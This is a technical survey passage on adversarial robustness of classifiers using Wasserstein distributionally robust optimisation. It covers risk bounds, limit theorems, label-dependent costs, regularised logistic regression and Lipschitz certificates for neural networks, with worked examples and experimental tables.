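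García Trillos and García Trillos computed bounds for 50 MNIST images of each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, using only groups of up to two or up to three classes. Allowing groups of three raised the bounds, but only slightly at small budgets. When they measured distance by the largest change in any pixel, the bounds rose in steps as the budget grew, because the distances between images cluster around certain values. With this distance and large budgets, the solver did not converge for cross-entropy within its iteration limit, but the bound for α = 0.75 was still available and is also valid for cross-entropy. These calculations used only 200 images and did not compare the bounds with the losses of trained networks.

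### Central limit theorems

A bound computed from a sample differs from the value for the whole population, and with a per-point budget the difference can be large even when the data differ only slightly. In an example by Kim and Kwon, three equally frequent classes sit at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, and the budget is ε = 1. The adversary can move all three points to the origin, so the optimal risk is 2/3. If the third point starts even slightly further left, the adversary can no longer make it meet either of the others, and the risk drops to 1/3. The probability that the optimal classifier assigns to the third class at the origin also drops, from 1/3 to 0.

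Kim and Kwon therefore replace c_ε with smoother costs, such as (‖x − x′‖/ε)^p, where p > 1 and the norm is Euclidean. As p grows, this cost tends to c_ε except at distance exactly ε. Their theorems cover the 0-1 loss with costs that are strictly convex functions of x − x′, grow faster than linearly and satisfy a further geometric condition.

Let R_n be the optimal risk for n independent observations, net of the transport cost, and R the corresponding value for the population. If the optimal dual values g_i for the population are unique, then √n (R_n − E[R_n]) converges in distribution to a normal variable with mean 0 and variance

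Σ_i ∫ g_i² dP_i − (Σ_i ∫ g_i dP_i)².

This is the variance of g_Y(X) for a random data point X with label Y. The proof works because the optimal dual values are bounded and Lipschitz, so replacing one observation changes R_n very little.

The theorem describes fluctuations around E[R_n], not around R. Because 1 − R_n is a maximum of averages over the sample, E[R_n] is at most R, but the theorem does not quantify the gap. Kim and Kwon remove this bias in their second theorem by adding random noise to every input, in both the sample and the population. If the noise distribution is smooth enough and the data do not have very heavy tails, the optimal risk for the noisy sample is asymptotically normal around the optimal risk for the noisy population. This theorem also requires the dual values to be unique, in this case for the noisy population.

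R_n may have no normal limit when the optimal dual values are not unique. Suppose two equally frequent classes each lie at a single point, and bringing the two points together costs a total of s < 1 per unit of mass. If the sample contains the classes in proportions 1/2 + δ and 1/2 − δ, then R_n = (1 − s)(1/2 − |δ|). For large n, √n δ is approximately normal but √n |δ| is not, so R_n has no normal limit. The dual values are not unique because any g₁ and g₂ that are at most 1 and add up to 1 + s are optimal.

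Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes whose distributions have densities and connected supports, provided that the optimal attack leaves some mass unpaired. For three or more classes, they prove that the optimal attack is unique under the same conditions on the distributions, but they have to assume that the dual values are unique. The multiclass limit theorems therefore depend on a condition that nobody has yet derived from simpler properties of the data.

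The optimal classifier for a sample has an adversarial risk on the population that exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times the order-1 Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population. For n observations in d dimensions with finite third moments, the expected excess is of order n^(−1/2) for d = 1 and at most of order n^(−1/d) for d ≥ 3. For images with 784 pixels, halving the n^(−1/d) bound would take 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many observations. Kim and Kwon also give a version for bounded data that replaces d with a measure of the data's intrinsic dimension, which can be much smaller than d.

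## Perturbation costs that depend on the label

The multiclass minimax theorems above forbid changes of label and charge the same price for moving an input whatever its class. Other models let the label matter in different ways, and authors describe four distinct set-ups as label-dependent:

- fixed labels, with one cost c(x, x′) for moving inputs of every class and an infinite cost for changing a label;
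- class-specific costs, where labels stay fixed but moving an input of class i costs c_i(x, x′) or has its own per-point budget ε_i;
- a label price, where the attacker may change a label for a finite amount κ on top of the cost of moving the input (κ no longer stands for the growth rate of the loss);
- weighted errors, where some mistakes count for more than others, which changes the loss f and leaves the transport cost alone.

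The dual formula for a fixed loss covers all four, but not all of the minimax theorems apply as stated. The last column of the table assumes that the learner may use any measurable randomised classifier and that the earlier conditions on the cost of moving inputs hold.

| Set-up | Duality for a fixed loss | Minimax theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels, common cost | proved | proved |
| Fixed labels, class-specific costs | proved | follows easily from the theorem for a common cost |
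| Label price added to the cost of moving | proved | follows easily for finite convex losses |
| Label price κ ≤ ε within a per-point budget ε | proved | open |
| Weighted errors, fixed labels | proved | proved |

### The dual formula with labels

The space of labelled inputs is Polish if the input space is, and the theorem of Zhang and colleagues allows infinite costs, so it applies to every row of the table. Let P_i again be the input distribution of class i multiplied by the class frequency. For class-specific costs and an average budget ρ > 0, the formula becomes

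L(ρ) = min_{λ ≥ 0} { λρ + Σ_i ∫ sup_{x′} { f(x′, i) − λc_i(x, x′) } dP_i(x) }.

The dual problem has one multiplier because the classes share one budget. If each class has its own average budget ρ_i, the theorem applies to each class separately and gives one multiplier per class.

The theorems of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, of Gao and Kleywegt, and of Blanchet and Murthy (2017 version) exclude infinite costs, so as stated they do not cover fixed labels. One can still apply such a theorem to each class separately, where all costs are finite, and let the attacker divide ρ among the classes. The Legendre transform of the attacker's best total is the sum of the class transforms, and transforming back gives the formula above.

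*Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a duality theorem for empirical distributions that allows lower semicontinuous costs that can be infinite. Its cost for regression is the squared distance between inputs plus ∞ · |y − y′|, which keeps the response y fixed. The paper justifies this by trust in the mechanism that generates y given x. It also puts an infinite cost on perturbations that would change an earlier model's prediction, so that the attacker's perturbations stay consistent with what that model has learned.

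Zhang and colleagues' theorem on per-point budgets requires a finite cost, but it still covers fixed labels. If the distance between two data points is d(x, x′), plus κ when their labels differ, then any κ > ε has the same effect as κ = ∞, because changing a label alone would exceed the budget ε. If κ ≤ ε, the attacker can change a label and still move the input by up to ε − κ.

### Two classes with different budgets

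Suppose that two classes are equally frequent and that an attacker cannot change labels but may move inputs of class 0 by up to ε₀ and inputs of class 1 by up to ε₁. In Euclidean space, the attacker can move an input x₀ of class 0 and an input x₁ of class 1 to the same point exactly when ‖x₀ − x₁‖ ≤ ε₀ + ε₁. The triangle inequality shows that this condition is necessary, and it is sufficient because the point a fraction ε₀/(ε₀ + ε₁) of the way from x₀ to x₁ is then within reach of both.

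Let D be the smallest probability, over all couplings of the class distributions p₀ and p₁, that paired inputs lie more than ε₀ + ε₁ apart. As with equal budgets, the optimal risk is at least ½(1 − D).

The learner can achieve this bound. By Strassen's theorem,

D = sup_B { p₁(B) − p₀(B^{ε₀+ε₁}) },

where, as before, B ranges over closed sets and B^r contains the points within distance r of B. Given B, let the learner predict label 1 on A = B ⊕ ε₁. No attack can then cause an error on a class-1 input in B. The attacker can move a class-0 input into A only if it starts in A ⊕ ε₀, which equals B^{ε₀+ε₁}. The risk is therefore at most ½[1 − p₁(B) + p₀(B^{ε₀+ε₁})], and choosing B well brings this as close to ½(1 − D) as desired.

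So the 2ε in the formula for equal budgets becomes ε₀ + ε₁. Pydi and Jog state their formula only for equal budgets, but its proof extends to unequal ones without new ideas.

The optimal risk depends only on the sum of the budgets, but the optimal classifier depends on each budget. Let ε be the mean of the two budgets, and suppose that predicting label 1 on a closed set A is optimal when both budgets equal ε. Let B be the set of points whose ball of radius ε lies inside A. The classifier can be adapted to budgets ε₀ and ε₁ by predicting label 1 on all points within ε₁ of B. Class-1 inputs that were safe remain safe. The class-0 inputs now at risk lie within ε₀ + ε₁ = 2ε of B, and all of these were already at risk.

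#### Normal distributions with budgets 0.2 and 0.8

Let the classes again be normal with means −1 and 1 and variance 1, and let the learner predict label 1 for x ≥ b. With ε₀ = 0.2 and ε₁ = 0.8, the attacker can cause an error on class-0 inputs above b − 0.2 and on class-1 inputs below b + 0.8. With Q as in the earlier example, the error probability is Q(b + 0.8) for class 0 and Q(0.2 − b) for class 1. At b = −0.3 both equal Q(0.5) ≈ 0.309, which is the optimal risk when both budgets are 0.5. Those budgets have the same sum as 0.2 and 0.8, so no classifier does better.

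| Threshold b | Error without attack | Attacked error, class 0 | Attacked error, class 1 | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.159 | 0.212 | 0.421 | 0.316 |
| −0.3 | 0.169 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.309 |

The threshold moves away from class 1, whose inputs the attacker can move farther. If the attacker can move only class 1 inputs, by a full unit, the optimal risk is still 0.309 and the threshold is −0.5.

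García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, derive a condition that an optimal decision boundary must satisfy when both classes have the same budget. For two budgets and a threshold b, the same reasoning gives

w₁p₁(b + ε₁) = w₀p₀(b − ε₀),

where w₀ and w₁ are the class frequencies and p₀ and p₁ now denote densities. Raising b slightly exposes class-1 inputs near b + ε₁ and protects class-0 inputs near b − ε₀, and at the optimum these effects cancel. If class 0 is three times as frequent as class 1, the threshold for budgets 0.2 and 0.8 is 0.80, compared with 1.10 for equal budgets of 0.5. The risk is 0.223 in both cases.

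García Trillos and Murray differentiate their condition to follow the boundary as the budget grows. They prove that in one dimension, under mild regularity conditions, the path starting from the best classifier for zero budget stays optimal up to some positive budget. The conversion above turns each classifier on that path into one that is optimal for unequal budgets with the same mean.

### Class-specific costs with three or more classes

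With more than two classes, the sum of the budgets no longer determines the risk. In the earlier example of an equilateral triangle of side 2, with one equally frequent class at each corner, the optimal risk is 1/2 when every budget is 1.1. If the budgets are 0.1, 1.1 and 2.1, their sum is the same but the optimal risk is 1/3. The attacker can make the third class meet either of the others, but the first two cannot meet because 0.1 + 1.1 < 2, so the learner can protect both by giving up the third.

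The minimax theorem of García Trillos and colleagues for the 0-1 loss and the theorem of García Trillos and García Trillos for convex losses both assume the same cost for every class. García Trillos and colleagues call their cost structure a modelling choice and leave others for separate study. In the arguments behind both theorems, the common cost seems to be only a convenience. It appears as c(x_i, x), the cost of moving a data point x_i of class i to a destination x. For example, the best meeting point for a group minimises a sum of these costs, one for each class in the group, and one can replace c by c_i in each term.

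A change of data space confirms this without repeating the proofs. Each class gets its own copy of the input space, and there is one additional copy that all classes share. All data of class i start on copy i. Moving from x on copy i to x′ on the shared copy costs c_i(x, x′), staying at the same point costs 0, and every other move has infinite cost. This defines a single cost on the larger space, and it satisfies the theorems' conditions if every c_i does.

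The enlarged game has the same value as the game with class-specific costs, whichever player moves first. Since c_i(x, x) = 0, the attacker can always move an input x to the same position on the shared copy, which hides its class from the learner. A learner who moves first can make the same prediction at a given position on every copy, so the attacker gains nothing by leaving inputs on their own copies. The minimax theorems therefore extend to class-specific costs, including per-point budgets ε_i in Euclidean space.

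For those budgets, the learner's dual problem has the same form, except that the ball around each point x_i has radius ε_i instead of ε.

### Logistic regression with a label price

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, allow the attacker to change labels at a finite price. Logistic regression with labels −1 and 1 gives each input a score β · x, and its loss is

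f(x, y) = log(1 + exp(−y β · x)).

The distance between (x, y) and (x′, y′) is ‖x − x′‖, plus κ if the labels differ. This is a metric, so the theorems of Gao and Kleywegt and of Zhang and colleagues both apply. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's original theorem does not, because it requires a convex data space, and a space with two separate labels is not convex. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues adapt its proof by splitting the mass that leaves each observation into one part for each label.

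#### The maximum over inputs and labels

For an observation (x̂, ŷ), the dual formula requires the supremum of f(x, y) − λ‖x − x̂‖ − λκ · 1[y ≠ ŷ] over both x and y. First fix y. The loss changes by at most ‖β‖_* per unit of distance, where ‖β‖_* is the dual norm, the fastest rate at which the score can change. As with the multiclass linear classifier of Ibrahim and colleagues, moving the input never pays if λ ≥ ‖β‖_*, and the supremum is +∞ if λ < ‖β‖_*. (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues print −∞ in their statement of this result, but their proof gives +∞.)

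The maximum over the two labels remains. Write t = ŷ β · x̂ for the margin, which is positive if the model classifies the observation correctly. Changing the label raises the loss by

log(1 + e^t) − log(1 + e^(−t)) = t.

The supremum is therefore f(x̂, ŷ) + max(0, t − λκ), and for N observations with margins t_i,

L(ρ) = min_{λ ≥ ‖β‖_*} { λρ + (1/N) Σ_i [ f(x̂_i, ŷ_i) + max(0, t_i − λκ) ] }.

The attacker gains most by changing the labels of observations that the model classifies correctly with a large margin. Changing a label gains t_i/κ per unit of budget, whereas moving inputs gains at most ‖β‖_*. Training minimises the expression jointly over β and λ, which is a convex problem.

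#### The limit as κ grows

As κ tends to infinity, the last term vanishes and the minimum is at λ = ‖β‖_*. The worst-case expected loss is then the average loss plus ρ‖β‖_*, which is logistic regression with a norm penalty. For a finite sample, a finite κ is enough. Since t_i ≤ ‖β‖_* ‖x̂_i‖, any κ ≥ max_i ‖x̂_i‖ removes the last term for every β.

For example, let β = 1 and ρ = 1/4, and suppose the observations at 1 and 3 have label 1 and those at −1 and −3 have label −1. The average loss without an attack is 0.181.

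| Label price κ | Mass whose label the attacker changes | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.681 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.931 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 0.556 |
| above 3 | none | 0.431 |

In the last row, no distribution attains the supremum.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues write that κ = ∞ reflects a belief that the input determines the label, because no distribution in the ball could then have both labels at the same input. This is incorrect. If the sample has one observation labelled −1 at 0 and another labelled 1 at 1, the attacker can move both to 1/2 without changing either label.

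If the cost κ of changing a label is infinite, every distribution in the ball has the same class frequencies as the sample. If 53 of 100 observations have label 1 but the population frequency is 50%, the population is then at infinite distance from the sample, so no ball around the sample contains it. With a finite κ, the difference in frequencies adds at least 0.03κ to the distance. The out-of-sample guarantee of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues requires the ball to contain the population with high probability, and they prove it only for finite κ.

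#### Experiments

In a simulation with ten input features and κ = 1, they recorded how often the worst-case loss was at least the trained model's loss on new data. For this to happen in 95% of runs, the radius had to be about 0.2 for 10 observations, 0.02 for 100 and 0.003 for 1,000. They read this frequency as the probability that the ball contains the true distribution, but the worst-case loss can exceed the trained model's loss on new data even when the ball does not contain that distribution. The inputs were standard normal, with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference, and every distribution on 1,000 points is more than 0.39 away from such a population. The ball of radius 0.003 therefore did not contain the population.

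On real data, they compared ordinary logistic regression, the version with a norm penalty (κ = ∞) and the version with κ = 1, averaging over 100 random splits. On the Ionosphere data set, the three methods classified 84.8%, 86.1% and 87.0% of test cases correctly. The κ = 1 version had the highest average accuracy on all six tasks, although on the three smaller data sets its lead over the norm penalty was less than the standard deviation between splits. The difference was clearer in conditional value-at-risk, the average over a fixed share of the worst losses, which was 4% to 43% lower with κ = 1 than with κ = ∞.

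The transport cost κ of changing a label also affects the worst-case misclassification probability. An observation with margin t > 0 is at distance t/‖β‖_* from the decision boundary, so the minimum transport cost of causing an error there is min(κ, t/‖β‖_*). The best attack is again greedy, with this cost in place of the distance. If κ is finite, lying farther than κ from the boundary therefore gives an observation no extra protection. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compute this probability with a linear programme.

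*Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues, 2024) combines a penalty for changing labels with a per-point attack. The training distribution may differ from the population in both inputs and labels, within a shared average budget, and after training an attacker may move each input by up to α. The attack turns the loss into log(1 + exp(−y β · x + a)), where a is α times a dual norm of β. This loss has the same maximum slope, so the derivation above still works. But for a > 0, changing the label of an observation with margin t > 0 now raises the loss by between t and 2t, so wrong labels do more damage when the inputs are also under attack.

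### Why label changes break the class-by-class formulas

In the multiclass theorems, the attacker's cost is Σ_i T(P_i, P_i′), where P_i′ is the attacked version of class i. García Trillos and colleagues define this cost as infinite if any P_i and P_i′ differ in total mass, because no coupling between them exists. Once labels can change, mass moves between classes and the cost no longer splits into one transport problem per class. The two-class formula doesn't allow label changes either, since it couples p₀ and p₁ with their original frequencies.

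Suppose all data are at one point with label 0, a second label is possible, and κ = 1/2. If labels are fixed, the learner always predicts 0 and has zero risk. If the attacker can change labels at a cost of κ per unit mass, it can relabel half the data. The learner then errs on half the data, and subtracting the attack's cost of 1/4 leaves the attacker a net gain of 1/4. The class-by-class formula assigns this attack an infinite cost because class 0 has lost half its mass.

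The minimax theorem survives if one moves the label price from the transport cost into the loss. Let ℓ(v, j) be the loss when the learner predicts the probabilities v and the label is j, and define

ℓ_κ(v, i) = max_j { ℓ(v, j) − κ · 1[j ≠ i] }.

The loss ℓ_κ is the highest loss, net of the label price, that the attacker can cause after moving an input of class i to its destination. When the learner moves first, the game with label price κ and loss ℓ has the same value as the game with fixed labels and loss ℓ_κ. Since ℓ_κ is a maximum of convex functions, it is convex, and the theorem of García Trillos and García Trillos applies to the game with fixed labels.

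In the original game, an attacker who moves first must also choose the new labels before seeing the classifier. This makes no difference for finite convex losses. At each location, the attacker's net gain is linear in the fractions of labels changed and the loss is convex in v, so a standard minimax theorem lets us swap the order of the two choices.

In the one-point example with the 0-1 loss, the learner's best strategy is to predict label 0 with probability 3/4. The attacker then nets 1/4 whether or not it changes labels, the same value as when the attacker moves first. If the learner always predicts 0, the attacker changes every label and nets 1/2. With two classes, randomising never helps the learner if labels are fixed, but it can help if the cost κ of changing a label is below 1. When κ ≥ 1, changing a label costs at least as much as the largest possible loss, so the effect is the same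 as forbidding label changes.

García Trillos and colleagues state without proof that, for powers of the distance, a game in which the attacker is penalised for transport corresponds to one in which the attacker has a transport budget. The two Legendre transforms from the duality proof can be used to show this. A learner who chooses f knowing P achieves inf_f E_P[ℓ], which is concave in P because it is an infimum of linear functions. The attacker's best value is therefore concave in ρ, and the minimax theorem for every penalty λ > 0 implies the theorem for every average budget ρ > 0.

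The reduction to ℓ_κ requires the cost of changing a label to be separate from the cost of moving the input. If the combined distance is limited to ε at each point, with κ ≤ ε, whether the attacker may change a label depends on how far the input has moved. In a Wasserstein ball of order p > 1, the cost is the p-th power of the combined distance, so the extra cost of changing a label grows with the distance moved. The theorems above do not settle whether the order of play matters in either case.

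### Weighted errors

Let w(i, j) ≥ 0 be the harm of predicting label j for an input of class i. A randomised classifier that predicts label j with probability v_j has loss ℓ(v, i) = Σ_j w(i, j)v_j. This loss is linear in v and therefore convex, so with fixed labels the minimax theorem of García Trillos and García Trillos applies as stated. The earlier theorem of García Trillos and colleagues does not apply, because it covers only the 0-1 loss. The general barycentre formula of García Trillos and García Trillos does not apply either, because it requires a loss that depends only on the probability of the true label.

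With two classes and per-point budgets, weighting errors by class has the same effect as changing the class frequencies. For the normal classes above with both budgets equal to 0.5, the best threshold is 1.10 when class 0 is three times as common as class 1, and also when the classes are equally frequent but errors on class 0 count three times as much. This equivalence does not hold for a shared average budget, because moving a class uses more of the budget when the class has more mass.

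Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, train neural networks with such weights. Their motivating example is malware detection, where classifying a malicious program as benign does more harm than the reverse. The attacker has the same per-point budget for every class, so only the loss depends on the label. A model in which only malware writers alter their files would use class-specific budgets instead.

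Their training objective adds a penalty to the usual loss on unperturbed inputs. The penalty uses a guaranteed lower bound on how far the true class's score stays above each other class's score under attack, and it weights each pair of classes by the harm of mistaking the true class for the other. Compared with a network trained for overall robustness, their networks had substantially lower weighted robust error on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with about the same accuracy. The authors chose the weights themselves because mistakes on these image data sets have no natural security consequences.

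When the weights are real numbers, their measure of performance differs from adversarial risk. It adds up w(i, j) over every wrong label j that the bounds fail to rule out, whereas an attacker can cause only one wrong prediction per input. If an attacker could make the classifier assign an image to either of two wrong classes, with weights 1 and 3, their measure would be 4, while the worst-case loss would be 3.

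## Restricted model classes and the cost of solving the dual

The dual has a single variable λ, but evaluating its objective requires computing φ_λ(x̂), the supremum of f(x) − λc(x̂, x) over x, for every observation x̂. For a neural network, this means searching over thousands of coordinates, with many local maxima. A search that stops at a local maximum that is not global underestimates φ_λ(x̂), so the resulting value is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on L(ρ).

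A second limit is that the minimax theorems for two or more classes, which concern the order of play, assume the learner can use any measurable classifier, whereas engineers train linear models or networks with a fixed architecture.

### Losses made of concave pieces

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn found that the inner problem is convex for a large class of losses. Here the cost is a norm, and the loss f is the maximum of concave, upper semicontinuous functions f_1, …, f_J on a closed convex set X. The loss itself need not be concave; the hinge loss, for example, is the maximum of 0 and a linear function.

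The supremum of a maximum is the maximum of the suprema, so each piece f_j can be treated separately. The penalty has the form

λ‖x − x̂‖ = max { z · (x − x̂) : ‖z‖_* ≤ λ },

where ‖·‖_* is the dual norm. Since f_j is concave in x, the penalty is linear in z and z ranges over a compact set, a standard minimax theorem allows the supremum over x and the minimum over z to change places:

sup_x { f_j(x) − λ‖x − x̂‖ } = min_{‖z‖_* ≤ λ} { z · x̂ + sup_x [ f_j(x) − z · x ] }.

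The last supremum no longer involves the observation, and for many losses it has a closed form. With N observations, L(ρ) is therefore the lowest value of λρ + (1/N) Σ_i s_i subject to

z_ij · x̂_i + sup_x [ f_j(x) − z_ij · x ] ≤ s_i and ‖z_ij‖_* ≤ λ for all i and j.

This is a finite convex programme with one vector z_ij for each observation and piece.

If a piece is not concave, the exchange gives only an upper bound, which can be useless. Let f(x) = x² on [−1, 1], with a single observation at 0 and cost |x|. The attacker does best by moving mass ρ to 1, so L(ρ) = ρ for ρ ≤ 1. After the exchange, the supremum of x² − zx is 1 + |z|, and the bound is 1, the highest loss on the interval, for every ρ.

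### When an order-1 ball becomes a norm penalty

For linear models the programme can shrink to a single formula. Let f(x, y) = ℓ(w · x − y), where ℓ is convex and S is its Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope it has or approaches. Suppose that the attacker cannot change y and that inputs range over all of Euclidean space. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, show that with p = 1

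L(ρ) = (1/N) Σ_i ℓ(w · x̂_i − y_i) + ρS‖w‖_*.

As in logistic regression with fixed labels, where S = 1, the attacker gains nothing by moving an input if λ ≥ S‖w‖_*, but can gain without limit if λ is smaller. The gain is unlimited because the slope of a convex function never decreases, so the slope of ℓ approaches S in absolute value far out in one direction. The dual objective is therefore minimised at λ = S‖w‖_*.

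The distance determines the penalty. With Euclidean distance, the penalty is the Euclidean norm of w. If distance is the largest change in any coordinate, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, as in lasso regression, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. If the attacker can also move y, the penalty is the dual norm of the longer vector (w, −1). This formula does not produce the squared penalty of ridge regression. However, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that for classification with a Euclidean penalty, each ρ has a squared penalty that gives the same solution.

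#### Bounded features

The attack behind the identity moves a share γ of one observation a distance Nρ/γ. Its expected loss approaches the formula's value only as γ tends to 0, so the attacker needs inputs arbitrarily far away. Such inputs are often impossible in real data. For example, pixel intensities lie in a known interval and blood glucose cannot be negative.

Take the hinge loss max(0, 1 − x) and a single observation at 2, where the loss is 0. On the whole line, the identity gives L(ρ) = ρ. If inputs must lie in [−B, B] with B ≥ 2, the attacker's best destination is −B, which raises the loss by 1 + B over a distance of 2 + B. Hence

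L(ρ) = ρ(1 + B)/(2 + B) for ρ ≤ 2 + B.

The factor is 3/4 for B = 2 and 9/10 for B = 8. The norm penalty is still an upper bound, but for B = 2 it overstates the attacker's gain by a third.

A second observation at 1/2 changes the result, because the loss there already has slope 1. With B = 2 and weight 1/2 on each observation, the attacker first moves the mass at 1/2 to −2, which raises the expected loss by 1 per unit of budget until ρ = 5/4. The identity holds for ρ up to 5/4 and fails for larger ρ.

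*Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (Chu, Lin and Toh, 2024) gives a condition that needs neither convexity nor strong duality. Let S be a constant such that no move from an observation changes the loss by more than S per unit of cost. Suppose also that every observation has destinations, at a finite cost of at least ρ, where the rise in loss per unit of cost is arbitrarily close to S. Then L(ρ) is the average loss plus Sρ. In the proof, the attacker sends a fraction ρ/c of each observation to such a destination, where c is the cost of getting there. With one observation at 2 and B = 2, the condition holds with S = 3/4 for ρ ≤ 4, which gives the correct factor.

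They also treat losses of the form f = ψ^p with ψ ≥ 0, for a ball of order p. Under suitable conditions,

L(ρ) = ( E_P̂[f(X̂)]^(1/p) + Sρ^(1/p) )^p,

where S now bounds the slope of ψ. The earlier result (s + √ρ)² for f(x) = x² and p = 2 is an instance. For least-squares regression with fixed y, the worst case is the square of the root-mean-square error plus √ρ‖w‖_*.

When ℓ consists of finitely many linear pieces, the problem remains convex and tractable with bounded inputs. A piece with slope a leads to the supremum of (aw − z) · x over X. If X is the whole space, this supremum is infinite unless z = aw, which requires λ ≥ |a|‖w‖_* and gives the norm penalty again. If X is bounded, the supremum is finite for every z, so smaller values of λ are feasible. The logistic loss cannot be written with finitely many linear pieces, and Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues call its problem with a compact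 input set intractable, though a decomposition algorithm by Luo and Mehrotra can still address it.

#### A weaker attacker can be harder to compute

Suppose the attacker must move each observation as a whole, by an average distance of at most ρ. If inputs are unbounded, the only observation is at 2 and ρ = 1, this attacker can move it no lower than 1, where the hinge loss is still 0. An attacker who can split the observation's mass can bring the expected loss arbitrarily close to 1.

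Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that the two attackers achieve the same value if, for every w, some observation lies where the loss has its steepest slope. For the hinge loss, this means no linear model has zero loss on the training data. The logistic loss never satisfies the condition because its slope only approaches the maximum. When the condition fails, the researchers know of no efficient method for the weaker attacker, but the worst-case expected loss remains a convex programme.

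The method extends to kernel models, which are linear in a transformed input Φ(x). Here the attacker moves Φ(x) directly and may reach points that do not correspond to any input. The result is only an upper bound on the worst case over inputs, and for the bound to hold, the radius must be multiplied by a factor. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), this factor is the larger of √(2γ) and 1.

### Fixing λ in advance

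In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) train neural networks with λ fixed instead of searching for its best value. They choose the network's weights to minimise the average of φ_λ.

A large λ makes the inner problem easy if the loss is smooth. Suppose the cost is the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² and the gradient of f changes by at most H per unit of distance. The curvature of f is then at most H in any direction, and the penalty subtracts 2λ from it. If λ > H/2, the function f(x) − λ‖x − x̂‖² is strictly concave, so gradient ascent finds its only maximum. A training step moves each observation to its maximum and then updates the weights using the loss there.

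By weak duality, λρ plus the average of φ_λ is an upper bound on L(ρ) for every budget. By complementary slackness, the bound is exact when ρ equals the average squared distance that the observations move. For f(x) = x², H is 2 and the method requires λ > 1. The best destination for an observation x̂ is then λx̂/(λ − 1). With observations at 0, 1, 2 and 4, setting λ = 2 doubles every observation, giving ρ = 5.25 and an expected loss of 21. Setting λ = 11 moves every observation by a tenth of its value, so ρ is about 0.05 and the expected loss is about 6.4.

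A large λ therefore makes the inner problem easy to solve but keeps the budget small. Sinha and colleagues accordingly claim moderate robustness with little more computation than ordinary training. Their method matched or outperformed heuristic defences against imperceptible perturbations.

The guarantee requires a smooth loss and a known bound H. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, t) and create kinks in the loss. Subtracting a quadratic penalty cannot make the loss concave around a convex kink, however large the penalty. For example, |x| − λx² has two maxima, at 1/(2λ) and −1/(2λ), for every λ > 0.

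### Certificates for neural networks

For any Lipschitz constant S of the loss, the order-1 worst case is at most the average loss plus Sρ. If each layer m of a network multiplies its input by a matrix W_m and then applies a function with Lipschitz constant 1, such as the ReLU, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the operator norms ‖W_m‖, where ‖W_m‖ is the most that W_m can stretch a vector. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues use this product to bound the worst case, but it is not convex in the weights, which makes training harder. For an attacker who cannot change labels, they replace the product with a multiple of the sum of the norms, which is convex and still gives an upper bound on the learner's best guaranteed loss if the multiple is large enough.

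The product of the layers' norms can be much larger than the network's Lipschitz constant, because the layers may stretch different directions. If one layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 1/10 and the next multiplies them by 1/10 and 10, the product is 100, but the output never changes by more than the input does. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks.

Even the exact Lipschitz constant can overstate the worst case. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with one observation at 2 and a loss of |x| for |x| ≤ 1 and (|x| + 1)/2 beyond. The Lipschitz constant is 1, but the loss changes at that rate only for |x| ≤ 1, and an attacker starting from 2 gains 1/2 per unit of budget.

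They tighten the bound for ReLU networks, which are linear on each of finitely many regions of the input space. The slope in the steepest region gives an upper bound. For the lower bound, they use only slopes along directions in which an input can move indefinitely without leaving its region, because a vanishing probability mass can then be moved arbitrarily far at that slope. The two bounds agree if the steepest region extends to infinity in its steepest direction. Checking every region is impractical, so a usable version includes only regions that contain observations.

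The same paper extends the upper bound to transformers. For Euclidean distance and 12 layers, the bound's explicit constant grows like the sixth power of the input dimension. The paper also states a linear lower bound for every differentiable network, but this can't hold in general, because a network with bounded outputs has bounded cross-entropy loss, so its worst-case loss can't keep rising in proportion to ρ.

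#### Attacks with an average budget

A later, retitled version of the paper computes a lower bound on the worst-case error using a two-stage attack. The first stage collects candidate destinations for each image by running existing attacks, or by a new search that follows the gradient until the network errs and then bisects back towards the original image. The second stage solves a linear programme to find how much mass to send to each candidate. Any solution is a permitted attack, so the resulting error cannot exceed the worst case, and the resulting accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

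Le and colleagues tested 18 image classifiers: ten for CIFAR-10, four for CIFAR-100 (the same kind of small photographs in 100 classes) and four for ImageNet (larger photographs). They used all 10,000 test images for each CIFAR data set and 5,000 for ImageNet. They measured distance as the largest change in any pixel value, with a radius of 8/255 for the CIFAR models and 4/255 for ImageNet. For one network per data set, the table gives the lowest accuracy under any of their attacks.

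| Data set | No attack | Per-point budget | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 55.5% | 25.2% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.5% | 27.7% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | 52.9% | 25.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

All three attacked columns use the same radius. Accuracy falls from left to right because an average budget lets the attacker leave the images that are hardest to attack unchanged and perturb the others more. A network's published accuracy under per-point attacks is therefore a poor guide to its worst case over an order-1 ball, the set that Lipschitz certificates cover.

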